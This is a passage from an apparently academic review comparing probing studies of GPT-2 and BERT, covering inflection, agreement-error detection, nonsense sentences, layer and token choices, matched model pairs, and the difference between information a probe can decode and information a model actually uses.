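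The two models are also close in accuracy on inflection. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for the grammatical form of a word, such as singular or plural for a noun and past tense or "-ing" form for a verb. The table shows the accuracy of their linear probes on English, in per cent, from the bottom of each network to the top.

| Model | Bottom | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | Top |
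|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2, largest | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

In the middle layers, probe accuracy for the smallest GPT-2 is 0.6 points below BERT's. Selectivity is also similar, at 54.1 points for GPT-2 and 55.6 for BERT, so the similarity in accuracy is not explained by the probe memorising words. Results for Llama 3, a generative model released five years after GPT-2, are no different from either model's in the middle layers. Li and Subramani found high accuracy on inflection in nearly all the models and languages they tested, with somewhat lower scores in Turkish.

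Inflection is an easy property to detect because a word's ending usually shows it, as in "keys" or "walked". Probes already score above 90% in the networks' lowest layers, where context has had little effect. On such a property, a model that sees only the preceding words should do about as well as one that sees the words on both sides.

Li and Subramani trained probes to identify which dictionary word a form belonged to, so that "walk" and "walked" counted as the same. Accuracy on this task also fell by a similar amount in both models, from 85.8% at the bottom of BERT to 50.7% at the top, and from 84.0% to 53.0% in the smallest GPT-2. Selectivity was low throughout, at most 17 points in these two models, so the probes were relying largely on memorised words.

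GPT-2 and BERT get similar scores even though their hidden states are structured differently. In the middle layers of GPT-2, a few of the numbers in each hidden state grow extremely large, and one or two directions account for most of the variation between hidden states. In BERT, the variation is spread over far more directions. A linear probe can read inflection from either model's hidden states because it needs only a direction that separates the classes, even if that direction accounts for very little of the variation.

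### Detecting agreement errors

The largest gap comes from an experiment on subject-verb agreement. Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained linear probes to find verbs that do not agree with their subjects, such as "are" in "The train are a good option for long trips". The probe classifies each token as an error or not from that token's hidden state alone, so it can succeed only if the verb's hidden state contains information about the mismatch with its subject.

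Davis and colleagues trained the probes on 1,936 sentences from essays by learners of English. Each sentence contained at least one agreement error, and the researchers had corrected all other errors. They then tested the probes on sentences built from templates, such as "The farmer near the parents smile", mixed with an equal number of correct ones. Their baseline was a rule that marks every verb as an error. It finds every error, so its recall is 1. In sentences with a single verb, half of the verbs it marks are correct, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. In sentences with more verbs, it marks more correct verbs as errors, and its F1 over the whole test is 0.43.

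Besides BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, Davis and colleagues probed ELECTRA and XLNet. ELECTRA learned to detect words that another model had swapped into a text. XLNet learned to predict the words of a text in shuffled orders, so it can use context on both sides without mask symbols. The researchers ran XLNet once with context from both directions and once with left context only. The table gives the F1 of each model's best layer. For the last column, they trained the probes on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had corrected.

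| Model | Trained on learners' essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| XLNet, both directions | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| XLNet, left context only | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Marking every verb | 0.43 | 0.43 |

On the learners' essays, GPT-2's best layer scores barely above the baseline of marking every verb, and its top two layers score only 0.21 and 0.25. BERT's first five layers are also close to the baseline, but its scores then climb to 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.89 at layer 12. Davis and colleagues take this rise as a sign that information about the noun's number reaches the verb in the middle of the network.

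The BERT probe seems to have learned something fairly general. It barely responded to other kinds of grammatical error. When Davis and colleagues removed the test verbs other than "is" and "are" from the training sentences, its scores hardly changed, as long as it had enough examples. But when the training sentences came from Wikipedia, its F1 on the same test fell by 0.16, and BERT's lead over GPT-2 shrank from 0.44 to 0.25. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the probe's training data.

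### Why GPT-2 scores so low on agreement errors

GPT-2's lack of right context can't explain the result, because the subject comes before the verb in all the test sentences. When GPT-2 reaches "smile" in "The farmer near the parents smile", it has already processed "farmer", and detecting the mismatch requires nothing after the verb.

XLNet provides a further check, since the researchers could switch its right context on and off. Switching it on raised the F1 from 0.48 to 0.59, still 0.30 behind BERT. XLNet is not a weak model in general. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) probed it on five of the tasks Tenney and colleagues had used. XLNet was within half a point of BERT on four of them, including dependency labels (93.9 against 94.2), and 1.4 points ahead on the fifth. Its description lengths were slightly worse than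 BERT's, but it showed no failure on these tasks like the one on agreement errors.

The training texts do not explain the ranking either. RoBERTa scored 0.21 higher than XLNet, although both were trained on a mixture of books, Wikipedia and web pages.

Training on wrong words may explain the scores better. ELECTRA, which has the highest score, was trained entirely to spot replaced words. BERT and RoBERTa had a little similar training, since random words replaced about 1.5% of their training tokens. To predict the original word at such a position, a model has to recognise that the visible word doesn't fit. GPT-2 and XLNet had no such training. Davis and colleagues say they can't rule this explanation out, although the replacements were rare.

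Earlier results from Liu and colleagues fit this too. One of their tasks was to find errors of every kind in learners' essays. They tested three versions of ELMo, which reads in both directions but isn't trained on text with replaced words. All three did better than GPT on average over the ten tasks, but on error detection they scored between 29.2 and 30.8, below GPT's 33.1 and BERT's 43.3. Reading in both directions did not help ELMo here, though the comparison is imperfect because ELMo combines two separate one-way networks.

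Training on replaced words can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and RoBERTa had about the same amount of it and still differ by 0.09. It also doesn't explain how GPT-2 could come within two points of human judges on the agreement pairs in BLiMP if its hidden states contain no usable sign of a wrong verb.

The position of the probe may explain the difference. GPT-2 chooses between "smile" and "smiles" from its hidden state for the preceding word, "parents". Once the verb is there, GPT-2 has to predict what comes next, and a record that the verb was wrong may not help much with that. BERT's training, by contrast, sometimes required it to correct a visible word from that word's own hidden state. If this is right, Davis and colleagues probed GPT-2 at a point where the information is no longer needed. Their results would then show that GPT-2 does not mark agreement errors on the verb in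 a linearly readable form, but not that it lacks knowledge of agreement.

### Nonsense words

Probes trained on ordinary text may rely on meaning as well as syntax. In "The dog chased the cat", a probe could identify "dog" as the subject because dogs often chase cats. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests this with test sentences from a collection of English web text with known parse trees. Wherever possible, it replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with made-up words that have suitable endings, and it leaves the trees unchanged. The result resembles Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where "the slithy toves" is recognisably a noun phrase although "slithy" and "toves" are invented words.

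The experiment uses the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and two kinds of probe, both trained on ordinary sentences. The structural probe's score here is the correlation between predicted and true distances in the parse tree. The perceptron probe learns distances of the same form, but they needn't be individually correct as long as the minimum spanning tree built from them matches the true parse. Its score is the share of correct edges.

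All three models did worse on the nonsense sentences with both probes, by an average of 15.4 percentage points with the perceptron probe. They still beat every baseline, and BERT led static word vectors with added position information by 20.4 points.

The structural probe gave a less favourable result. The strongest simple baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, predicts the tree made of the most frequent edges in the training data. Its score is the same on ordinary and nonsense sentences, so any change in a model's lead comes from the model's own score. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 dropped below the baseline and, at 0.580, scored slightly lower than a rule that links each word to the next (0.584).

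With the structural probe, GPT-2's hidden states predict the syntax of nonsense sentences no better than word order does, but with the perceptron probe they do better than any of the baselines. These results are compatible because distances can match the whole tree poorly and still identify many of the right edges. A researcher who had used only the structural probe, however, might have concluded that GPT-2 encodes almost no syntax apart from meaning.

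The probes were trained without any nonsense words, and the paper points out that the drop may be due to the probes rather than the models. The drop therefore also doesn't measure how much syntax the models lack. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense sentences too, which would require many more invented words.

The paper also warns against reading too much into high scores. By Cayley's formula, n words can form nⁿ⁻² different trees with undirected, unlabeled edges. Five words can form 5³ = 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others, which helps explain why baselines that ignore the words do so well. With directions and the collection's 36 dependency labels, the number rises to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. Recovering only the undirected, unlabeled edges is therefore a much smaller problem than producing a full grammatical analysis.

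### A comparison across 208 datasets

Each of these experiments covers a handful of models and properties. The broadest comparison is *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2024), in which Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues probed 59 models using 208 datasets on morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of each model for every dataset, and used control tasks and description length to check that the probes were reliable.

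To summarise the scores, they calculated each model's mean winning rate, which is how often it beat the others. They compared architectures only among models with up to 220 million parameters, because there were no very large models of BERT's type. The mean winning rate was 52% for five encoder-only models, which have BERT's two-way attention, and 21% for six generative models.

A winning rate ignores the size of each win, so a model that always lost by a tenth of a point would get the same rate as one that always lost by twenty points. Using the last layer also affects the result, since GPT-2 has by then lost some of the information about inflection that Li and Subramani found in its middle layers. Even so, a difference of 31 points across so many datasets is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one task or one probe.

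The gap was widest in morphology and syntax. Many of these datasets concern individual words, and Waldis and colleagues think generative models do worse on them because the context available to a word depends on its position.

They examined this more closely using the 20 most common words in three part-of-speech datasets. Probes should tag such frequent words easily and consistently. Typical accuracy was higher with BERT and RoBERTa than with GPT-2, and accuracy varied less from word to word. Larger generative models did better than GPT-2, but even Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did not match BERT, which has 110 million.

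Llama 3 did slightly better than BERT on inflection at the top of the network, so size seems to help with inflection but not enough with part of speech. The difference makes sense if the important factor is access to the words that follow. The inflection of "walked" is visible in its ending, but "that" is a determiner in "that dog barked" and a conjunction in "I know that dogs bark". A model that has only reached "that" often can't tell which it will be, however many parameters the model has.

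Both architecture and further training to follow instructions affect these scores. Waldis and colleagues also compared generative models and encoder-decoder models, which combine a two-way encoder with a generative part, before and after this training. On average, the training raised the winning rate by 10% in morphology and 5% in syntax but lowered it by 3% in semantics. Its effects varied widely between models.

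### How much of the evidence is comparative

Few studies in this large literature make such comparisons. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer models that appeared by the end of July 2025. Of these, 59% study only models that read in both directions, 28% study only generative models, and 13% compare the two. Of the more than 3,000 results in its database, 30% come from BERT itself and 58% from BERT or its variants. Waldis and colleagues found the same imbalance in an earlier survey of 274 probing studies. Researchers had tried 72% of all probing tasks on BERT, but had tried the most popular task, part of speech, on only 23% of the models.

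Graichen and colleagues also found that 85% of 147 studies that use probes report recovering syntactic information. Among 56 studies that compare layers, the middle layers most often give the best results for syntax, which agrees with what Oota and colleagues found for tree depth in both GPT-2 and BERT.

Graichen and colleagues warn that that figure may be inflated, because researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure. They also found that probes succeed about equally often on all kinds of syntactic phenomena, whereas the models themselves are much better at choosing between sentences for some phenomena, such as agreement, than for others, such as quantifiers. If probes succeed regardless of how well a model handles a construction, we can learn little from their success about how well the model knows that construction.

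## Whether GPT-2 and BERT are compared on equal terms

A higher probe score for BERT than for GPT-2 can have many causes. The two models had different training objectives, learned from different texts and split words into different tokens. GPT-2 computes a token's hidden state without using the words to its right, while BERT uses the words on both sides. Many comparisons involve models of different sizes. The researcher also decides which layer to read and how to combine several token vectors into one, and these choices can favor one model. The higher score would show that filling in blanks teaches a model more grammar than predicting the next word does only if the difference in objectives caused it.

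Even the test sentences can favour one model. The agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected come from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's training data but not GPT-2's, so BERT may already have seen some of them.

### The ceiling on left context

"The old man the boats" is a grammatical sentence in which "old" is a noun, meaning old people, and "man" is a verb, meaning to operate. Most readers take "the old man" for a noun phrase and have to start again when they reach "the boats". GPT-2's hidden state for "man" depends only on "The old man", so it is the same in "The old man slept", where "man" is a noun. Any probe on that hidden state, however large, must give "man" the same tag in both sentences and get at least one wrong. BERT's hidden state for "man" can differ between the two sentences because BERT also uses the words after it.

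This puts a ceiling on GPT-2's score. If C is the text up to and including the word, the best a probe can do is choose the most likely tag given C:

expected accuracy ≤ average over words of max over t of P(t | C)

Suppose, for illustration, that C settles the tag of 95% of words and leaves two equally likely tags for the other 5%. The best possible probe gets all of the settled words right and half of the others:

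0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

No probe on these hidden states can be expected to exceed 97.5%, however much grammar the model has learned. A model could have learned that "man" is sometimes a verb and still have no way to identify it as one here. BERT's ceiling on the same words could be 100%. Tenney and colleagues found a gap of 1.7 points between GPT and BERT on parts of speech, which is smaller than the 2.5-point gap between these invented ceilings.

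Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, show the effect in a generative Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used five-word sentences, each with a subject, a verb and an object, and trained probes on the hidden state of each word separately to predict properties such as whether the object is animate. With BERT, accuracy was high at every position, even before the word whose property was being predicted. With Llama, the probes did badly until that word had appeared.

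### Ways to show GPT-2 the whole sentence

One remedy is to probe a later word. For "The old man the boats", the probe would receive GPT-2's hidden state for "boats" and predict the tag of "man". In the Llama results, accuracy stayed fairly stable across the later words when the property belonged to the subject, which suggests that this can work, at least in short sentences. But a low score would be ambiguous, because GPT-2 might never have represented "man" as a verb, or it might have done so without keeping that information in the hidden state for "boats".

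Another remedy is to feed the model the sentence twice and probe the second copy. By the time GPT-2 reaches the second "man", it has already processed "the boats". *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) shows that with k copies, a word in the last copy can attend to every word in the k − 1 earlier copies, but only to itself and the words before it in its own copy. Adding more copies brings this closer to two-way attention.

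Kukić and colleagues tested repeating the input on seven generative models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four labelling tasks, such as marking names. With the best number of repetitions for each model, average F1 ranged from 79.7 to 83.8, compared with 78.5 for the much smaller RoBERTa. But they fine-tuned their models, and they argue that a model needs this training to make full use of the extra copies. A probing experiment freezes the model, so repetition may help less.

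Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, did use repetition with an unmodified GPT-2, but they trained no probe on it. They measured the lengths of hidden states and the angles between them. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer generative models, hidden states that point in a similar direction to the hidden state of a function word, such as "the", tend to be short. This effect's correlation with the distinction between function words and content words reached 0.8 and weakened in higher layers. BERT and GPT-2 do share this pattern, but we learn little about repetition from it, because we can usually recognise a function word without seeing what comes after it.

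A more drastic option is to remove the restriction on attention and train the model further. *LLM2Vec* (2024) does this with Llama and Mistral models, then trains linear classifiers on their frozen hidden states to label parts of speech, phrases and names. Removing the restriction without further training made most scores much worse, but training on masked tokens then improved them for every model and task. The original left-to-right versions had already outscored the masked model used as a baseline, so a large generative model can do better than a masked one even when it sees only left context. Feng and colleagues found that the same treatment left Llama's hidden states with more information about later words but less about earlier ones, until another round of training corrected this. A more basic problem for comparing GPT-2 with BERT is that the retrained model is no longer GPT-2.

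Another remedy is to give both models only the preceding words, which removes BERT's advantage. When Oota and colleagues did this, BERT still scored higher. This is the most direct control for context that anyone has applied to these two models. The larger probing comparisons, such as *Holmes*, have not used repetition or any similar remedy.

### Which layer to read

At "man", GPT-2's final hidden state has to be useful for predicting the next word, and BERT's for predicting "man" itself. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied the effects of this difference by training a left-to-right model and a masked model with the same architecture, starting parameters and text. They took a word's hidden state, found the most similar hidden states at the same layer, and counted how many shared some property with it, which didn't require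 training a probe.

One property was the word's supertag, a detailed grammatical label that Liu and colleagues had also used in 2019. Voita and colleagues split it into one part about the preceding words and another about the following words, which allows a fair test of a model that has seen only the preceding words. In the left-to-right model, information about the preceding syntax increased in the lower layers, then faded as information about the coming words developed. In the masked model, information about the word's identity faded as the model added context, then returned in the top layers, where supertags also became harder to recover.

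Both kinds of model therefore lose syntactic information near the output, but GPT-2 seems to lose more. In Li and Subramani's results on inflection, BERT leads the smallest GPT-2 by 4.2 points at the top of the network, seven times its lead halfway up.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied this more broadly, with 58 word features and ten models. The features are mostly human ratings and reaction times, such as how concrete a word is or how quickly people recognise it. For each feature, model and layer, they trained a linear probe and calculated its selectivity. When they ranked layers by selectivity, 0.86% of the best layers in generative models were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 7.41% in masked models. When they used raw scores instead, the figures were 0.52% and 29.66%.

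These percentages show how often a late layer scored highest, not how far late layers fell below the best one. On average, selectivity in the last fifth of layers was 0.070 below its peak in the generative models and 0.054 below it in the masked models, on a scale where 1 would mean explaining all the variation in a feature. For raw scores, the drops were 0.051 and 0.027. Probing late layers therefore puts generative models at a greater disadvantage, but the difference is modest.

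Size may also explain some of the difference. The generative models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, while the masked models all had fewer than 0.6 billion, so the smallest generative model was about 25 times as large as the largest masked one. The models tested included BERT but not GPT-2, and the features concern word meaning more than grammar.

Still, the direction agrees with what Li and Subramani found for GPT-2 itself. Feng and colleagues say the last layer is the one most often chosen for probing large generative models, and *Holmes* probes it too. This choice probably accounts for some of the lead *Holmes* reports for masked models, though nobody has measured how much. Using the same layer number in every model doesn't make the comparison equal either. Diego-Simón and colleagues probe layer 16 in all three of their models, which is two-thirds of the way up the 24 layers of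 the larger BERT but halfway up the 32 layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7b.

The better method is to probe every layer and choose the best one using sentences kept out of the final test. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes at 26 points each in the smaller BERT and the smallest GPT-2, including points between the two steps of each layer. In both models, the best point was just after attention in the eighth of the 12 layers. At that point, the GPT-2 probe recovered 77.6% of the edges in the parse trees. Hewitt and Manning had reported 79.8% for the smaller BERT on similar newspaper text, but they prepared the sentences differently, so the gap of about two points is only a rough guide.

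Parse trees are a fairly favorable test for GPT-2, because the structural probe compares two words at a time and the later word's hidden state can include information about both. But GPT-2 and BERT are alike in more than their overall scores. Vigneaux and colleagues also scored each grammatical relation separately in BERT, GPT-2 and three other models. In all five, the probes did worse on relations that tend to span more words and on relations in which the governing word varies more in meaning.

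A technical difference could also have distorted the comparison. BERT rescales its hidden states after every step, whereas GPT-2's grow very long in the top layers. Rescaling GPT-2's hidden states lowered the best score from 77.6% to 77.4%. The effect exceeded 1.5 points only near the top of the network, which is one more reason not to rely on the last layer.

### From tokens to words and sentences

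Linguistic labels apply to whole words, but BERT and GPT-2 often split the same word into different tokens. A researcher could represent a word by the vector of its first token, the vector of its last, or an average. The choice matters less for BERT, because each token's vector can contain information about the rest of the word. If GPT-2 receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics", its hidden state for "ling" can't reflect the ending that marks the word as a noun. Using the first token would therefore put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, and averaging would mix two incomplete states with a complete one. The last token seems the fairest choice. Vigneaux and colleagues used a weighted average for all their models, so their score for GPT-2 may be slightly too low.

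The same problem arises with whole sentences. BERT's input starts with a special token whose hidden state can summarise the sentence, and many researchers probe only that state. GPT-2's first token has no access to later tokens, so a summary would have to come from the hidden state of the last token or an average over all tokens.

Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and as an average over 50 sentences from the web. Adding context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, which is more than the average drop in selectivity from reading a late layer in either kind of model. They conclude that the extraction method can affect results as much as the choice of model does.

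### One architecture, five objectives

To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers have to train models themselves. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained five versions of the smaller BERT on the same books and Wikipedia articles. One learned to fill in masked words, as BERT usually does. Another learned to spot words that had been shuffled or replaced at random. The other three objectives seem to have little to do with grammar. One version predicted only the first letter of each masked word. Another predicted the remainder when the sum of the word's character codes is divided by five. The last predicted one of five labels that were assigned at random and so carried no information about the language.

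The table gives the accuracy of probes on the best layer of each version, in per cent.

| Property | Masked words | Altered words | First letter | Character codes | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the parse tree | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| Top constituents | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
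| Number of the subject | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Number of the object | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

Training a model to fill in masked words has no general advantage over other objectives. For example, a probe is slightly better at telling whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural when the model was trained to predict sums of character codes than when it was trained to fill in masked words. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training data and the size of the model matter more than the objective.

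I would be cautious about that conclusion if it rested on these probes alone, and their smaller models show why.

In a version with four layers, the model trained on random labels scored 83.8% on the number of the subject, and the masked model scored 83.5%. The random-label model also scored higher on tree depth and top constituents. Since random labels can't teach grammar, much of the probes' accuracy must come from something else. Each probe had a hidden layer and 100,000 training sentences, and the scores are plain accuracies, not corrected for selectivity.

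The experiment also bears on the idea that BERT detects agreement errors so well because its training included some wrong words. The version trained entirely on altered words was 4.8 points better than the masked model at detecting swapped neighbouring words, but 2.1 points worse at detecting a replaced noun or verb. Training on altered words seems to help a model detect the same kind of alteration, but not necessarily other kinds. All five versions had two-way attention and none predicted the next word, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-2's objective would have done.

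### Matched pairs of models

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, made that comparison possible with Ettin, a set of paired masked and generative models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same dimensions and were trained with the same recipe on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in their training objective and the direction of attention.

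The masked models did better at classification and at retrieving relevant documents. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a generative model with 400 million scored 88.2. The generative models did better on average at tasks that call for producing text, but on one set of science questions the masked model with 400 million parameters scored 35.6 and the generative model of the same size scored 33.6. Training a finished generative model on masked tokens for another 50 billion tokens did not raise its MNLI score to the masked model's level.

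These results come from downstream tasks, and Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the models for the classification tasks. The results show what each model can learn to do, which may have little to do with how much grammar a probe would find in its frozen hidden states. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) comes closer to grammar by testing the Ettin models on constructions such as "not to mention", but it also tests behaviour. Neither the masked nor the generative models do consistently better. In one set of results, the masked model leads by 93.3 to 84.4 at 400 million parameters, but the generative model leads by 92.2 to 71.9 at 1 billion.

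In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) compared matched pairs of masked and generative models in English and Japanese, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained each pair on 10 or 20 billion tokens and then taught the models to produce sentence embeddings, single vectors that capture the meaning of a sentence. The masked model was better in all four pairs, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. But generative models of the same sizes that had already learned from about 10 trillion tokens beat the masked models every time after the same embedding training.

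Before the embedding training, all the models were fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The generative models still used GPT-style attention at that stage. The table gives the scores, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Language and size | Masked | Generative, same data | Generative, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.5 billion | 40.4 | 0.3 | 47.1 |
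| English, 1 billion | 49.3 | 22.3 | 52.9 |
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | 7.8 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 8.1 | 11.0 | 37.7 |

In English, the masked model does much better than the generative model when both are trained on the same amount of data, but the generative model does better when it has 500 to 1,000 times as much data. In Japanese, the masked model has no advantage even with equal data. Okada and colleagues warn that the paired models also differ in some details of architecture. Still, the English results show that a difference in training data can reverse the ranking, so it is risky to attribute a gap between GPT-2 and BERT to their training objectives.

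The length of training may also matter. The masked model's lead on English sentence embeddings shrank from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the main training stage to 1.5 points at the end of training. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar tendency in models that learned an artificial language. The language was generated from a known grammar, so the best possible predictions were also known. The generative models learned much more slowly than the masked ones but ended up closer to the best possible predictions.

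### Which claims hold up

The evidence is strongest for the similarity between the two models. Vigneaux and colleagues compared models with the same number of layers, on the same sentences and at every depth, and found syntax easiest to read at the same depth in both. The training texts still differed, but that is more likely to create differences between models than to hide them. The nearly equal results on inflection in the middle layers are also fairly secure, since inflection hardly depends on the words that follow.

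BERT's hidden state for a single word often contains more information about the word's role in the sentence than GPT-2's does. For words like "man" in "The old man the boats", this is because BERT can attend to later words and GPT-2 can't. The reader needs "the boats" to tell that "man" is a verb. The difference doesn't imply that BERT has learned more grammar.

The evidence for that stronger claim is much weaker. BERT's lead in the experiment by Oota and colleagues and its lead on agreement errors in the one by Davis and colleagues are the hardest gaps to explain away, because they remain when both models have enough context. But in both cases the models differed in training text as well as objective. The gap in *Holmes* combines these differences with unequal context and the use of the last layer.

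No study seems to have trained grammatical probes on a matched pair of masked and generative models. The closest, by Voita and colleagues, compares neighbouring hidden states instead. The Ettin models would make this experiment possible. A researcher could probe every layer, read the last token of each word, and separately score the words whose labels can be determined from the preceding text. If the masked model still did better on those words, the training data, size and tokens could not explain the difference. The cause would have to be the training objective or training with two-way attention, which Ettin does not separate.

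## How information can be decodable and yet unused

Even if a probe could read the grammatical number of "keys" equally well from a masked and a generative model, researchers still wouldn't know whether either model uses that information when it chooses between "are" and "is".

### The argument from decoding to use

Claims that a model uses some piece of grammar often rest on an argument like this:

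1. A probe predicts a property, such as number, from a model's hidden states.
2. So the hidden states encode the property.
3. So the model represents the property.
4. So the model uses the property to produce its output.

A successful probe, with good baselines and control tasks, is enough to show that a model encodes information if "encode" means only "contain in a form that this probe can extract".

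A system that encodes information represents it only if the information has some function in the system. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but few people would say that the tree represents its age. A probe's score doesn't show that the decoded information has such a function in the model.

Use requires evidence about the output. A model uses the information that "keys" is plural if changing that information, and nothing else, would change the output in the way that number predicts. Let h be the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet", and let h′ be the same vector except that it encodes a singular subject. The model uses number here if

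P(are | h′) / P(is | h′) < P(are | h) / P(is | h)

To say that a model uses information is to make a claim about what would happen if its hidden state were different, so training a probe can't test it. Whether the model uses the information also depends on which output is being considered. GPT-2 might use the subject's number to choose "are", for example, but not to choose the word after it.

The linear representation hypothesis is that models store properties as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also separates claims about how a representation forms from the input from claims about whether the model uses that representation to produce its output.

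### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests of whether a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property (Information), the model must use that information to perform the task (Use), and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation).

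A successful probe is enough to meet the Information criterion. But Use is a separate criterion, so the last two steps of the four-step argument are in the wrong order. A researcher would have to show that the model uses the property before concluding that the model represents it.

To test whether a model uses a property, Harding proposes changing the hidden state to make the property harder to read while leaving other properties alone. The property has to be harder to read in every way the later layers might plausibly read it, because otherwise they could still recover it by a route the researcher missed. The other properties have to stay intact because damaging them could make an unused property look used. In "The man with the children waves at us", an attempt to erase the number of "man" might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject. BERT might then choose the wrong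 verb even if it had never used the number of "man".

To show that a model uses grammatical number, erasing it must also make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing number changes this to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99%, the intervention has affected tense, and the result is not evidence about whether the model uses number.

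The third criterion helps to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the hidden state so that it encodes "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

No experiment can try every probe or check every other property, so evidence that a model uses information is a matter of degree. Harding also describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

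Philosophers have objected to parts of this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general, and that the third criterion is unnecessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes, but still requires that a representation be used. For questions about grammar, I think the link to a task is an advantage, since a model may well use grammatical number to choose a verb but not to choose a preposition.

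### A network with an idle property

A very small network shows how information can be perfectly decodable and have no effect. Suppose it reads openings such as "Yesterday the keys" and predicts only whether the next verb will be singular or plural. Its hidden state has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The second, h₂, is 1 for the past and −1 for the present. The output is

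P(plural verb) = σ(4h₁ + 0h₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The table shows what happens to the output for "Yesterday the keys" when we change the hidden state.

| Change | Hidden state | Probability of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 98% |
| Tense switched to present | (1, −1) | 98% |
| Tense erased | (1, 0) | 98% |
| Number switched to singular | (−1, 1) | 2% |
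| Number erased | (0, 1) | 50% |

A probe that checks whether h₂ is positive identifies the tense of every sentence correctly, but nothing we do to h₂ changes the output.

A better probe would not show which property the model uses, because number and tense differ in their output weights, 4 and 0, and a probe is not given those weights. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, and so are past and present tense, probes for the two properties would have the same accuracy, selectivity and description length.

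GPT-2 and BERT contain information that they don't use. Only attention moves information between tokens, and no attention layer follows GPT-2's last hidden states, so the last hidden state for "keys" serves only to predict the word after "keys". A probe may easily read "plural" from that hidden state, but the state can't affect a later choice between "are" and "is". The same is true of BERT's top hidden state for "keys" when BERT fills in a masked verb.

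We should expect generative models to hold a lot of unused information, because they lose almost nothing about the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard conditions a decoder-only model almost surely gives any two different texts different hidden states at the last token. They compared about 5 billion pairs of texts, drawn from a set of 100,000, in GPT-2 and other models and found no pair with the same hidden state. Given GPT-2's hidden states at every position in one layer, their algorithm exactly recovered every 20-token text they tried. So the hidden states preserve every detail of the text, whether or not it matters for the next word. But the theorem doesn't show how easily a probe could extract any of those details.

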